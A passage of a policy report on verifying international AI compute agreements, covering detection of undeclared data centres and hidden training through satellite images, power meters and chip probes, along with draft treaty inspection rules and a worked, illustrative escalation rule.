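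Occasional mistakes can be much larger. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, and first calculated its power as 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of its size. Combining several sources gives better estimates. For each building at Stargate Abilene, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

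### Finding a site that nobody declared

An undeclared site has no declared figure to compare with a power reading, so the verifier first has to find the building. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Joshua Clymer tested how well a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. A verifier would also need to know the classifier's false-alarm rate, since warehouses and factories vastly outnumber data centres.

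Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

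Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though a single centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Electricity records would show such a building's load whatever its roof looked like. A data centre draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other customers also have large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, with 70% confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and note that it probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Aluminium smelters, chip factories,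 paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses can also look similar in a utility's records.

The number of candidates grows quickly as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, the United States also has millions of commercial customers whose steady loads could hide a small group of chips.

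Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images and electricity records together to narrow the list of candidates more than either would alone. Electricity records could flag a plain building that has no visible cooling but has a 10 MW connection, and images could help rule out a factory that has a large electricity bill but no equipment for removing the heat. This would still leave a list of buildings to ask about, and a cryptocurrency mine would look suspicious in both the images and the records.

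### How much confidence to put in an anomaly

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using unusual power consumption as a reason to inspect. They point out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in publicly available satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites would show the digging. They think an in-person inspection "should be straightforward" once a site's consumption looks anomalously high.

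One proposal is that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre. Because a converted smelter could draw as much power as a working one, these visits would be closer to routine inspections of large electricity users than to responses to an anomaly. Visiting every smelter has the advantage of not singling anyone out.

Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but give it no role at 1,000 or below. Their draft would prohibit unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 would draw about 30 kW at full load, including cooling. Other methods would have to find nearly all unmonitored clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents.

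Aaron Scher is also an author of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is much more doubtful that power use would expose a secret data centre. It considers a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think that is probably too little to give a secret site away. They expect developers to be able to train a model across distant sites, and they expect that a state determined to break an agreement could afford the lost efficiency, even if it added 30% to the cost.

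Their other doubt concerns rising efficiency. Computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so matching the performance of today's 10 MW cluster would take 6.3 MW next year and about 1 MW in five years. Training methods are improving too, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. If both trends continued, the power needed to reach that level would fall almost fivefold each year, and a project that needed 100 MW would need only 10 MW after about 18 months.

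The two works conflict less than they seem to, because one mostly covers very large sites and the other covers small ones. A large unexplained load is a good reason to ask questions, and perhaps to visit. But the absence of one is weak evidence that a country has no secret chips, and that evidence will get weaker each year. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing on tracking chips from the factory, while also watching data centres.

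### Why equal energy can mean unequal work

At a declared site, the verifier knows which chips are present and can compare the power they draw with the work the owner reports. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham published two papers on what a power meter outside the owner's control could add to this check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much undeclared computation could take place without making the meter reading look wrong.

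The energy that a meter records has three parts:

total energy = energy for declared operations + energy for undeclared operations + overhead

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The overhead is the electricity the machine uses anyway, for example in cooling and idle circuits. If every operation used the same amount of energy and the overhead were known, the verifier could subtract the overhead and the energy needed for the declared work from the total electricity used. The remainder would be the energy used for undeclared work.

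But the energy used per operation varies with how many bits represent each number, which values the chip multiplies, how far the data travel and what voltage the chip uses. The researchers measured an A100, the Nvidia model before the H100. Across all the number formats they tried, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Within one 16-bit format common in AI work, it used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

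If a meter records 1,000 joules of computing, the chips could have performed 500 trillion operations at 2 picojoules each or 1,000 trillion at 1 picojoule each. Even a perfect meter could not distinguish between these two cases.

To avoid accusing honest owners, the verifier has to allow for the most energy the declared work could plausibly have used. If the work used less, undeclared operations could have used the difference. The more work an owner declares, the larger this difference becomes. But undeclared operations also need time on the chip, and a chip that is fully occupied with declared work has no time left for them.

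Kimpson and his co-authors calculated both limits and took the smaller one. That limit is highest when declared work uses about 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point, the meter reading could not rule out undeclared computation equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work could use simpler kinds of arithmetic, which the chip performs faster.

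This worst case combines several unfavourable conditions that may never occur together, so the researchers also directly tested pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In the most successful pair, one run contained extra computation worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, too high for a power reading to be a useful check on its own.

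### What extra checks add

The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most undeclared computation, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 |
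| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Overhead is that of a chip already in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work lowers the limit the most, because it replaces a wide range of possible energy use with a measurement. It works only if the verifier knows the clock speed, which goes together with the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues write that nobody has a deployable way to check the clock speed, though they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect it. Without such a check, the limit would stay at about 1.

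The figure of 0.34 also depends on the verifier's hardware using nearly the same energy as the owner's. Energy use differed by no more than 2% to 3% across four A100s of the same model. The researchers estimate that the limit would be about 0.54 if the verifier used another manufacturer's chips.

The last two rows rely on assumptions about what a violator would do. The researchers measured the energy used by a small section of a trained language model and assumed that undeclared work would use at least as much. They warn that this is a case study and that other useful computation might use less. So a verifier could not achieve the figure of 0.059 today by adding checks.

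A discrepancy of 0.059 would still matter at a large site. If the same share applied to all 100,000 chips in the hypothetical state, it would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, which is larger than one of the 5,000-chip clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart. At 0.41, it would equal 41,000 chips. These figures are only illustrations, because the researchers have not worked out a limit for a whole facility. The real limit could be higher, since an owner can choose how to distribute declared work among many chips.

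There are other reasons to think the published limits are too low for real sites. The researchers could not vary the chip's voltage, and they used its built-in sensor rather than a meter on the supply cable. An outside meter would also record power used for cooling and electrical conversion, which adds uncertainty.

### The rhythm of training

A meter that takes readings often enough can also show patterns in power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests draw power less regularly, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

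*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program to find this beat in the power supply of a whole data centre. The program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next, even if it drifts. Engineers use the same method to follow ships by sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

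Allowing for drift matters because slow or overheated equipment changes the pace of real training. When the researchers simulated moderate drift, a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found only 23% of training runs. Their program found all of them, and 96% under extreme drift. It wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute recordings that contained no large training run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The hourly data that the Sacramento utility searched to find cannabis growers would therefore be useless, and so would most electricity bills. A verifier would need to install its own meter, but it would be fairly modest and could sit outside the computing halls.

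A false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at every compliant site. The researchers therefore combined a whole day's recordings into one test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

They also tested eight kinds of concealment. Seven hid at most 24% of the five-minute recordings. The eighth, in its most effective form, hid 73%, but the daily test still caught 87% of the runs that used it, including 44% within the first hour. Most of the remaining 13% produced so little evidence that the test would not have flagged them however long it ran. In trials with a small language model, this kind of concealment also meant that the owner needed 93% to 267% more computation to train the model equally well. Nobody knows whether that would hold for the largest models.

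At these error rates, the daily test would flag about 4 of the 5 violators in the earlier example of 1,000 sites, along with about 1 compliant site, if all five violators used the strongest concealment. About 80% of flags would be right, up from 8% with the simple comparison of records.

However, all the power readings came from a simulation. The researchers based the training part on published measurements, but operators keep measurements of ordinary AI use private, so the researchers had to construct that part themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The test also detects a regular beat in power use, which can come from other programs or from servers that process prompts in large batches, not only from training. The power controller on a single A100 produced a beat within the range of frequencies that the test searches. Training jobs small enough to be allowed under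 an agreement would also trigger the test.

If harmless beats like these affected 5% of compliant sites, the share of correct flags would fall back to 8%. A verifier could reduce these false flags by recording each site's normal patterns before monitoring began, but inspectors would need access to the site first. Equipment that steadies a data centre's power draw to help the grid could also weaken the signal, and the verifier might then have to place its meter closer to the chips.

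Even a correct detection does not show how large the training run is. The verifier would need to know how much computation took place to determine that, and total energy is a poor measure of computation.

### A probe on a single chip

Measurements at the chip can be more specific. In two earlier experiments, researchers trained classifiers on examples of different kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp used the electric current a chip draws and identified training with 97% accuracy, while Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip's sensors and reached 98%. For the concealed workloads that were hardest to detect, the detection rate fell to 48% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate back to at least 98% by adding another test.

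Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach that does not need examples of training. The verifier records the chip while it does the work its owner has declared, and later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200, took about 200,000 readings a second, and collected 23.4 hours of data. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

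The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training concealed in five different ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is for one chip. If 100,000 chips each had their own probe and the same rate, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate for busy chips could be higher, because the tested chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson also trained only one small model on one chip, and did not test the detector against owners who adapted their concealment to it.

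The method depends on the reference recordings. In a small side test, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, so the verifier would have to record over several days. If the recordings leave something out, the monitor can fail obviously or without any visible sign. When they contained no idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. When idle time was missing from only one of the two sets of recordings that the method uses, the monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working.

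Inspectors can expose that fault by running a training job themselves. The properly prepared monitor flagged every recording of known training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them. A monitor that passes this check may still miss other kinds of hidden work, but if a monitor has never been checked, the absence of flags provides very little assurance.

According to Kimpson, an alarm shows that the chip did something undeclared, which may or may not have been training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation. The owner may have forgotten to declare a new program.

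### What finer readings expose

As with household meters, more frequent readings reveal more. Two readings a second could show when a company starts and stops training. How often power use rises and falls during training also depends on the size of the model and how the company divides the work among its chips, so a competitor might learn something from that too.

Readings taken close to a chip can reveal the design of the model running on it. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on hidden computation, cite experiments in which researchers worked out a model's structure and some of its training settings from a chip's magnetic emissions, or from the traffic between the chip and its memory. A probe that a verifier installs to check for prohibited training might therefore also collect trade secrets.

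The extra checks are more intrusive than the meter. To re-run declared work, the verifier needs the program and data the owner used. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak information, which they call "a tall order". To make reference recordings, inspectors need temporary access to the owner's chips and a list of everything the owner intends to run on them.

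The facility meter is easier to accept because its readings are much coarser. The verifier could also process them on site and delete everything except the daily result unless the test raised an alarm. The owner would want to examine the equipment to check that it did this, and the verifier would want to check that the owner had not altered the equipment while examining it.

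## What draft AI agreements say, and a worked escalation rule

A mismatch in a data centre's chip or power accounts gives inspectors a right to enter only if an agreement says so. The main proposals for AI agreements describe the grounds for entry in only a few words. The table compares the wording of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with that of Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*).

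| Proposal | Ground for entry or closer investigation | Size of mismatch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, treaty text | "credible information about dangerous AI activities" | No figure | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Scher and colleagues, appendix | "anomalously high power" | No figure | Not specified |
| Wasil and colleagues | "suspicions of noncompliance" | No figure, only chip imports "far exceeding" known needs | A question for future research |
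| Baker and colleagues | "Ambiguous findings" | No figure | The verifier |
| Harack and colleagues | A request "to see a particular site" | Not part of their definition | The verifier |

### Two grounds in one draft

In the appendix to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, anomalous power use leads directly to an inspection. The appendix describes the first months of the agreement, when governments would still be finding unmonitored chips. Around the tenth day, international inspectors would investigate every site with especially high or anomalous power use. The draft doesn't specify how high power use must be to count as anomalous.

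The draft treaty's article on challenge inspections doesn't mention electricity use. It requires "credible information" but doesn't define the term, so a government could argue that a high electricity reading is credible information only about electricity. A chip discrepancy might be stronger grounds for an inspection, because the draft treats breaches of its chip rules as dangerous activities, and those rules require parties to declare any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

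An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the decision. The Council acts only by consensus, so either country could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, even after a mismatch in its accounts. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Both countries would still see the evidence, because they would receive all the data that the treaty's technical body collects.

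The draft is much more precise about deadlines. A state must acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the Council approves an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the Council has no deadline for its own decision, so a case could stall for months. The article on disputes also names no higher body that an inspected state could appeal to.

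Each party would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The United States and Russia accepted a similar number, 18 a year, under the New START nuclear treaty (Wasil et al.).

Other parts of the draft would prevent many innocent mismatches. Owners would update a register of serial numbers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. If the hypothetical state with 12,000 missing chips said, when asked, that it had re-exported 3,000 and that 1,000 had failed, the verifier would already have the transfer notices and destruction certificates, or would know that they didn't exist.

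### What the other proposals leave open

Wasil and colleagues leave the powers of a verification agency, the handling of disputes and the choice of penalties to later research, but they think responses should be proportionate. Evidence of small-scale chip smuggling, for example, should bring a milder response than evidence of an illegal training run.

Baker and colleagues describe each step of their series of responses in more detail. In a focused investigation, the verifier would use its normal methods more intensively, for example by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. It wouldn't see information that the agreement normally protects until the next step. Even then, the owner's employees would check the declarations first, and the verifier would read the owner's code only as a last resort. This orders the steps by intrusiveness, but it doesn't establish what evidence justifies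 moving from one to the next.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers methods of detecting violations but not enforcement. In its simplest method, states report their data centres and inspectors routinely check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. These visits need no trigger, but they can't reach unreported sites.

Harack and colleagues define a challenge inspection solely by the fact that a state requested it. They warn that a state could abuse this right by requesting inspections for reasons unrelated to the agreement. They also note that a government may be unable to show evidence from secret intelligence without revealing how it got it. Shared accounts largely avoid both problems. The accused state can check the figures itself, and a rival can't easily invent a shortfall at a military base that has no chip account.

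### Weighing everything known about a state

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the IAEA evaluates a state as a whole, rather than one account at a time, and which of its methods could work for AI. About once a year, IAEA analysts compare what the state has reported, what the agency has collected through inspections and other fieldwork, and what other sources show, such as news reports or information from other governments.

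Krawec reviewed 24 of the agency's tools. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant submits. The AI version would be a hardware inventory report listing a data centre's chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Listing the other equipment could help expose missing chips, because an owner who moved 5,000 chips elsewhere might leave behind the switches and cooling that served them. Krawec thinks such reports would be hard to introduce soon because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

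A database of public information would be much easier to build, because researchers could do it without any government's permission. The IAEA's database collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day. Software ranks each item by its likely relevance, and analysts confirm or discard it. An AI version could include shipping information, so it might reveal a large delivery before the buyer's next declaration was due.

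Sources that agree may still share one origin, as the press reports and the research group's account of Megaspeed's imports did. Weighing all the evidence together also gives analysts more discretion, and in Sacramento discretion allegedly let ethnicity influence which homes came under suspicion.

Krawec recommends cross-checking the three kinds of information but doesn't say how badly they must conflict before inspectors act. A verifier could use fixed thresholds to determine whether it may visit a site, and the cross-checks to help choose which eligible sites to visit first.

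### How many hidden chips would matter

The escalation rule worked out below is an illustration. No government or researcher has proposed it, and most of its numbers are assumptions.

The rule first needs a size of violation to detect. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. By their calculation, one H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 11,700 days to perform that many. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the time for a larger group is:

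days = 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

A state that hid 1,000 H100s could break this limit in 12 days. If the verifier compared accounts every 90 days, a state could break it between comparisons with as few as 130 hidden chips. Electricity records are useless for finding groups that small, so enforcing a limit this low would depend almost entirely on tracking individual chips.

The illustration therefore uses a limit 100 times higher, 10²⁶ operations. This is about ten times the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the largest training runs as of 2024.

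| Hidden H100s | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 | 11,700 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,170 |
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 234 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 47 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 12 |

The rule aims to detect 5,000 missing H100s at one site. That many chips would take almost eight months to reach the higher limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest the stricter aim of making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. If a state could otherwise use 100,000 chips, the verifier would have to detect any hidden group of more than 1,000.

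### Tolerances for the three accounts

There are 1,000 sites in the example, and suppliers have delivered 10,000 H100s to each. At five of the sites, the owner has secretly moved half the chips elsewhere. Each account has its own tolerance:

- **Shipments:** the buyer must confirm the serial number of each chip within 14 days of its expected arrival.
- **Chip register:** the chips listed at a site may fall short of deliveries by up to 1,000, after routine corrections.
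- **Electricity:** a site may draw up to 33% less power than its delivered chips would normally need.

The 1,000-chip tolerance is a placeholder. A verifier would set the real one by auditing compliant owners and choosing a number that only 5% of them exceeded in a year. An owner could try to pass this test by listing the missing chips as present, but that would be risky at a site with routine inspections. Half the listed chips would be absent, so inspectors who checked four at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one missing, unless the owner had installed convincing dummies.

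The 33% tolerance comes from the IAEA's method for nuclear material. Suppose an estimate of the number of chips from a power reading has a standard error of 2,000 chips, or 20% of the delivered stock. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 2,000 = 3,290 chips, or 33%. A real shortfall of 5,000 chips would trigger the alarm 80% of the time.

The owner could lower that 80% by wasting electricity. Heaters drawing about 5 MW would replace the power that the missing chips used, so the meter reading would look normal. Inspectors would notice the heaters if they visited, but a normal reading would give them no reason to visit. If a site instead draws a third more power than its declared chips need, the verifier would ask about undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, since either would make the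 meter reading too low.

The 5% false-alarm rates are for a whole year. If the verifier compared accounts every quarter and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate each time, about 19% of compliant sites would receive at least one false flag a year, assuming the errors were unrelated. To keep the yearly rate at 5%, it could accept only about 1.3% each quarter. The electricity tolerance would then rise to about 45%, and the chance of detecting a 5,000-chip shortfall in any one quarter would fall to 60%. The chance of detecting it over a year would be between 60%, if the same error recurred each quarter, and 98%, if the errors were unrelated.

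### When both tests go wrong together

The verifier first compares the register with shipments, which flags 5% of compliant sites and 90% of violators. It then checks the electricity use of the flagged sites, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection probability. If the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, the results are:

- Compliant sites flagged by both tests: 995 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5
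- Violators flagged by both tests: 5 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 3.6
- Share of flags that are right: 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 2.5) = 59%

About 8% of the flags raised by the first test alone would be correct. Adding the second test turns a weak reason for suspicion into a fairly good one, but misses about one more violator.

Late deliveries can undo most of this gain, because chips waiting in a port lower both the chip count and the power reading. The table shows the effect if late deliveries cause some of the first test's false flags and the second test repeats all of those false flags.

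| Share of first-test false flags due to late deliveries | Compliant sites flagged by both tests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 59% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 33% |
| 25% | 14.3 | 20% |
| 50% | 26.1 | 12% |
| All | 49.8 | 7% |

Even a 10% overlap almost halves the share of flags that are correct. If late deliveries caused all the false flags, adding the second test would make the results worse, because it would clear no compliant sites and still miss a fifth of the violators the first test found.

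To fix this, the verifier would check for late deliveries before counting low power as separate evidence. The owner would report where the uninstalled chips are, and the verifier would subtract them from the number that should be drawing power, then check the warehouse. Suppose half the false flags come from late deliveries, and warehouse receipts and short visits clear 90% of those without clearing any violators. About 3.7 compliant sites would still be flagged, and 49% of the remaining flags would be on violators.

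### The steps from a query to a full inspection

The rule has four steps. The last column gives the expected number of sites reaching each step in a year if the tests' errors are unrelated. The figures for a full inspection also assume that a limited visit clears 90% of compliant sites and confirms 90% of violations.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | Sites per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
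| Query | One account outside its tolerance | The verifier's staff | Five days to reply | 50 compliant, 4.5 violators |
| Request for documents | No reply, or a reply that leaves more than 1,000 chips unexplained | The verifier's staff | Ten days to supply them | At most the same |
| Limited visit | A second account outside its tolerance, after allowing for stored chips, and no outside record that explains the gap | The chief inspector | Access within two days | 2.5 compliant, 3.6 violators |
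| Full inspection | More than 1,000 chips still missing after the visit, refusal of the visit, or a missing chip found at an undeclared site | The chief inspector, unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it | Access within one day | 0.25 compliant, 3.2 violators |

At the second step, the documents must come from someone other than the owner, such as a warehouse company, a foreign customs office or the supplier's returns department, because the owner's own papers could be false, as leases in the Super Micro case allegedly were. The limited visit covers one question at one place. If the owner says the chips are in storage, for example, inspectors go to the warehouse, where they see boxes and serial numbers but no running models.

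The owner has to explain the gap during the first two steps. To go beyond those steps, the chief inspector has to show in writing that the evidence meets the condition in the table, but does not have to prove a violation. This resembles the IAEA's standard that existing information is "not adequate", except that the rule here includes numbers.

Before a full inspection, the party can appeal to three technical experts, who have two days to check the calculations and determine whether inspectors overlooked a document. Cameras and seals stay on the site in the meantime. An appeal can't contest the tolerances themselves, which the parties would review once a year.

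The rule limits false alarms to a yearly average of 50 compliant sites queried, three visited and one fully inspected. The verifier would publish how many cases it opened and how many it cleared at each step. If cleared cases exceeded the limit two years in a row, it would have to raise a tolerance or find a better test. In the appendix by Scher and colleagues, high power use leads directly to an inspection. If every site flagged by the first test here were also inspected directly, a party with 400 of the 1,000 sites would expect about 22 inspections a year, more than the 20 allowed in Scher and colleagues' treaty text.

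Because the rule is cautious, it misses some violators at every step, and only an expected 3.2 of the five reach a full inspection. A verifier would also need random inspections so that the others face some risk of discovery.

The four steps take about 21 days, so with quarterly comparisons, an owner who moved chips just after one comparison could have about 111 days before a full inspection. 5,000 H100s would need 234 days, so the inspection would come soon enough to interrupt them. But if all five violators belonged to one state and pooled their 25,000 missing chips, they would need only 47 days, and the verifier would have to compare accounts at least every 26 days to act in time. Shipment records and power meters could probably support that, but a register that owners update every 90 days could not.

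### Staying just under the tolerance

Once the parties know the tolerance, a violator can stay below it. A state with 100 sites could remove 999 chips from each without exceeding the 1,000-chip tolerance at any of them. That would give it almost 100,000 chips to use in secret, enough to reach the 10²⁶ limit in 12 days.

The verifier can respond by also testing each state's total. Honest errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel, while removed chips always add to the shortfall. If 5% of compliant sites show shortfalls above 1,000 chips and the errors follow a bell curve, the standard error for one site is about 608 chips. For 100 sites with unrelated errors, it is 608 × √100 = 6,080, and the alarm threshold for the total is about 10,000. The state could therefore hide only roughly a tenth as many chips as with site tests alone before it had an even chance of being flagged.

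This calculation is optimistic, because chip records don't follow a bell curve and one software fault could affect all 100 sites. The verifier could also choose the site tolerance at random between, say, 500 and 1,000 chips and reveal it after each comparison. The parties could still check the subtraction afterwards, but a violator could not safely plan for a mismatch of 999 chips.

### Flooding the inspectors

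A party could also create so many harmless mismatches that inspectors have no time for those that hide violations. For example, it could delay paperwork at 195 compliant sites to conceal violations at five others. If the verifier could make only 20 visits and chose among the 200 sites at random, it would have a 41% chance of visiting at least one violator. The yearly cap in the draft treaty makes this tactic more attractive, since 20 inspections of harmless sites would protect the rest of the country from inspection until the next year.

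In the illustrative rule, queries and document requests don't count towards any cap, because they take the verifier little effort and put most of the work on the party that caused the mismatches. A party with more than three times the expected number of mismatches would have to recount its whole stock with inspectors present, and pay for the recount. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that the cost of focused investigations gives owners a reason to keep careful records. They note that the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by having a plant's inventory re-established, which is slow and expensive.

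The recount would also punish honest but disorganised parties, especially in the first years of an agreement. A government with a poor customs service might have three times the normal number of mismatches without meaning to. The parties could waive the charge for the first two years and offer help with record-keeping, but they should not waive the recount, because without it the verifier can't tell disorganisation from flooding.

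### When a party refuses to explain

The rule allows a full inspection if a party refuses a limited visit, so in effect it treats the refusal as evidence against that party. The objection is that honest states also have secrets, and a defence ministry might refuse to let foreign inspectors near its computers whatever the chip count.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when compliant owners rarely refuse. Of the sites that both tests flag, about 3.6 are violators and 2.5 are compliant. If 80% of the violators and 20% of the compliant owners refuse a visit, 85% of refusals come from violators. If 60% of compliant owners refuse instead, as might happen at military sites, only 66% of refusals come from violators, not much more than their 59% share of the flagged sites.

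Baker and colleagues suggest that the enforcing parties could presume a refusal indicates a real violation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second is fairer in a case like this because nobody has to claim that the chips are being misused. Baker and colleagues also consider shutting down a suspect's AI computing during an investigation in extreme cases, but that would not affect 5,000 chips that had already left the declared site. Suspending new chip deliveries would suit this case better because it would at least stop the gap from growing.

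The verifier can also reduce the number of honest refusals by offering alternatives. Harack and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have sometimes measured an object from the outside instead of looking inside, or let the host cover sensitive equipment. They think inspectors walking through a data centre would learn little of value beyond the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. They also advise states to keep AI chips away from military equipment, so that inspections reveal less. Refusing a visit, a visit with sensitive equipment covered and a video inspection would be harder to defend than refusing only the first offer.

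### Political discretion

Governments may not want a numerical rule to determine when they confront another state. North Korea responded to a demand for access to its sites by announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a council might reasonably delay an inspection during a military crisis. A fixed rule could also force inspectors to pursue a clerical error in a friendly country while ignoring a credible informant elsewhere.

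Even with the rule in place, a party with evidence from an informant could still request an inspection under the ordinary procedure, whatever the accounts showed. Most of the rule's automatic steps are letters and short visits, which are less accusatory if everyone knows a calculation prompted them. The IAEA's experience suggests that complete discretion has a drawback too, since it made special inspections so exceptional that officials avoided asking for them.

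The last step does need political judgment, which is why the council can stop a full inspection. If the United States and China were the only members, a three-quarters vote would require both, so neither could block an inspection alone. They might refuse to join such an agreement. Scher and colleagues gave both countries a veto because they think no agreement can work without both countries. If the two insisted on keeping the veto, the agreement could at least require the council to vote within a week and publish the result, along with the number of chips still unexplained.
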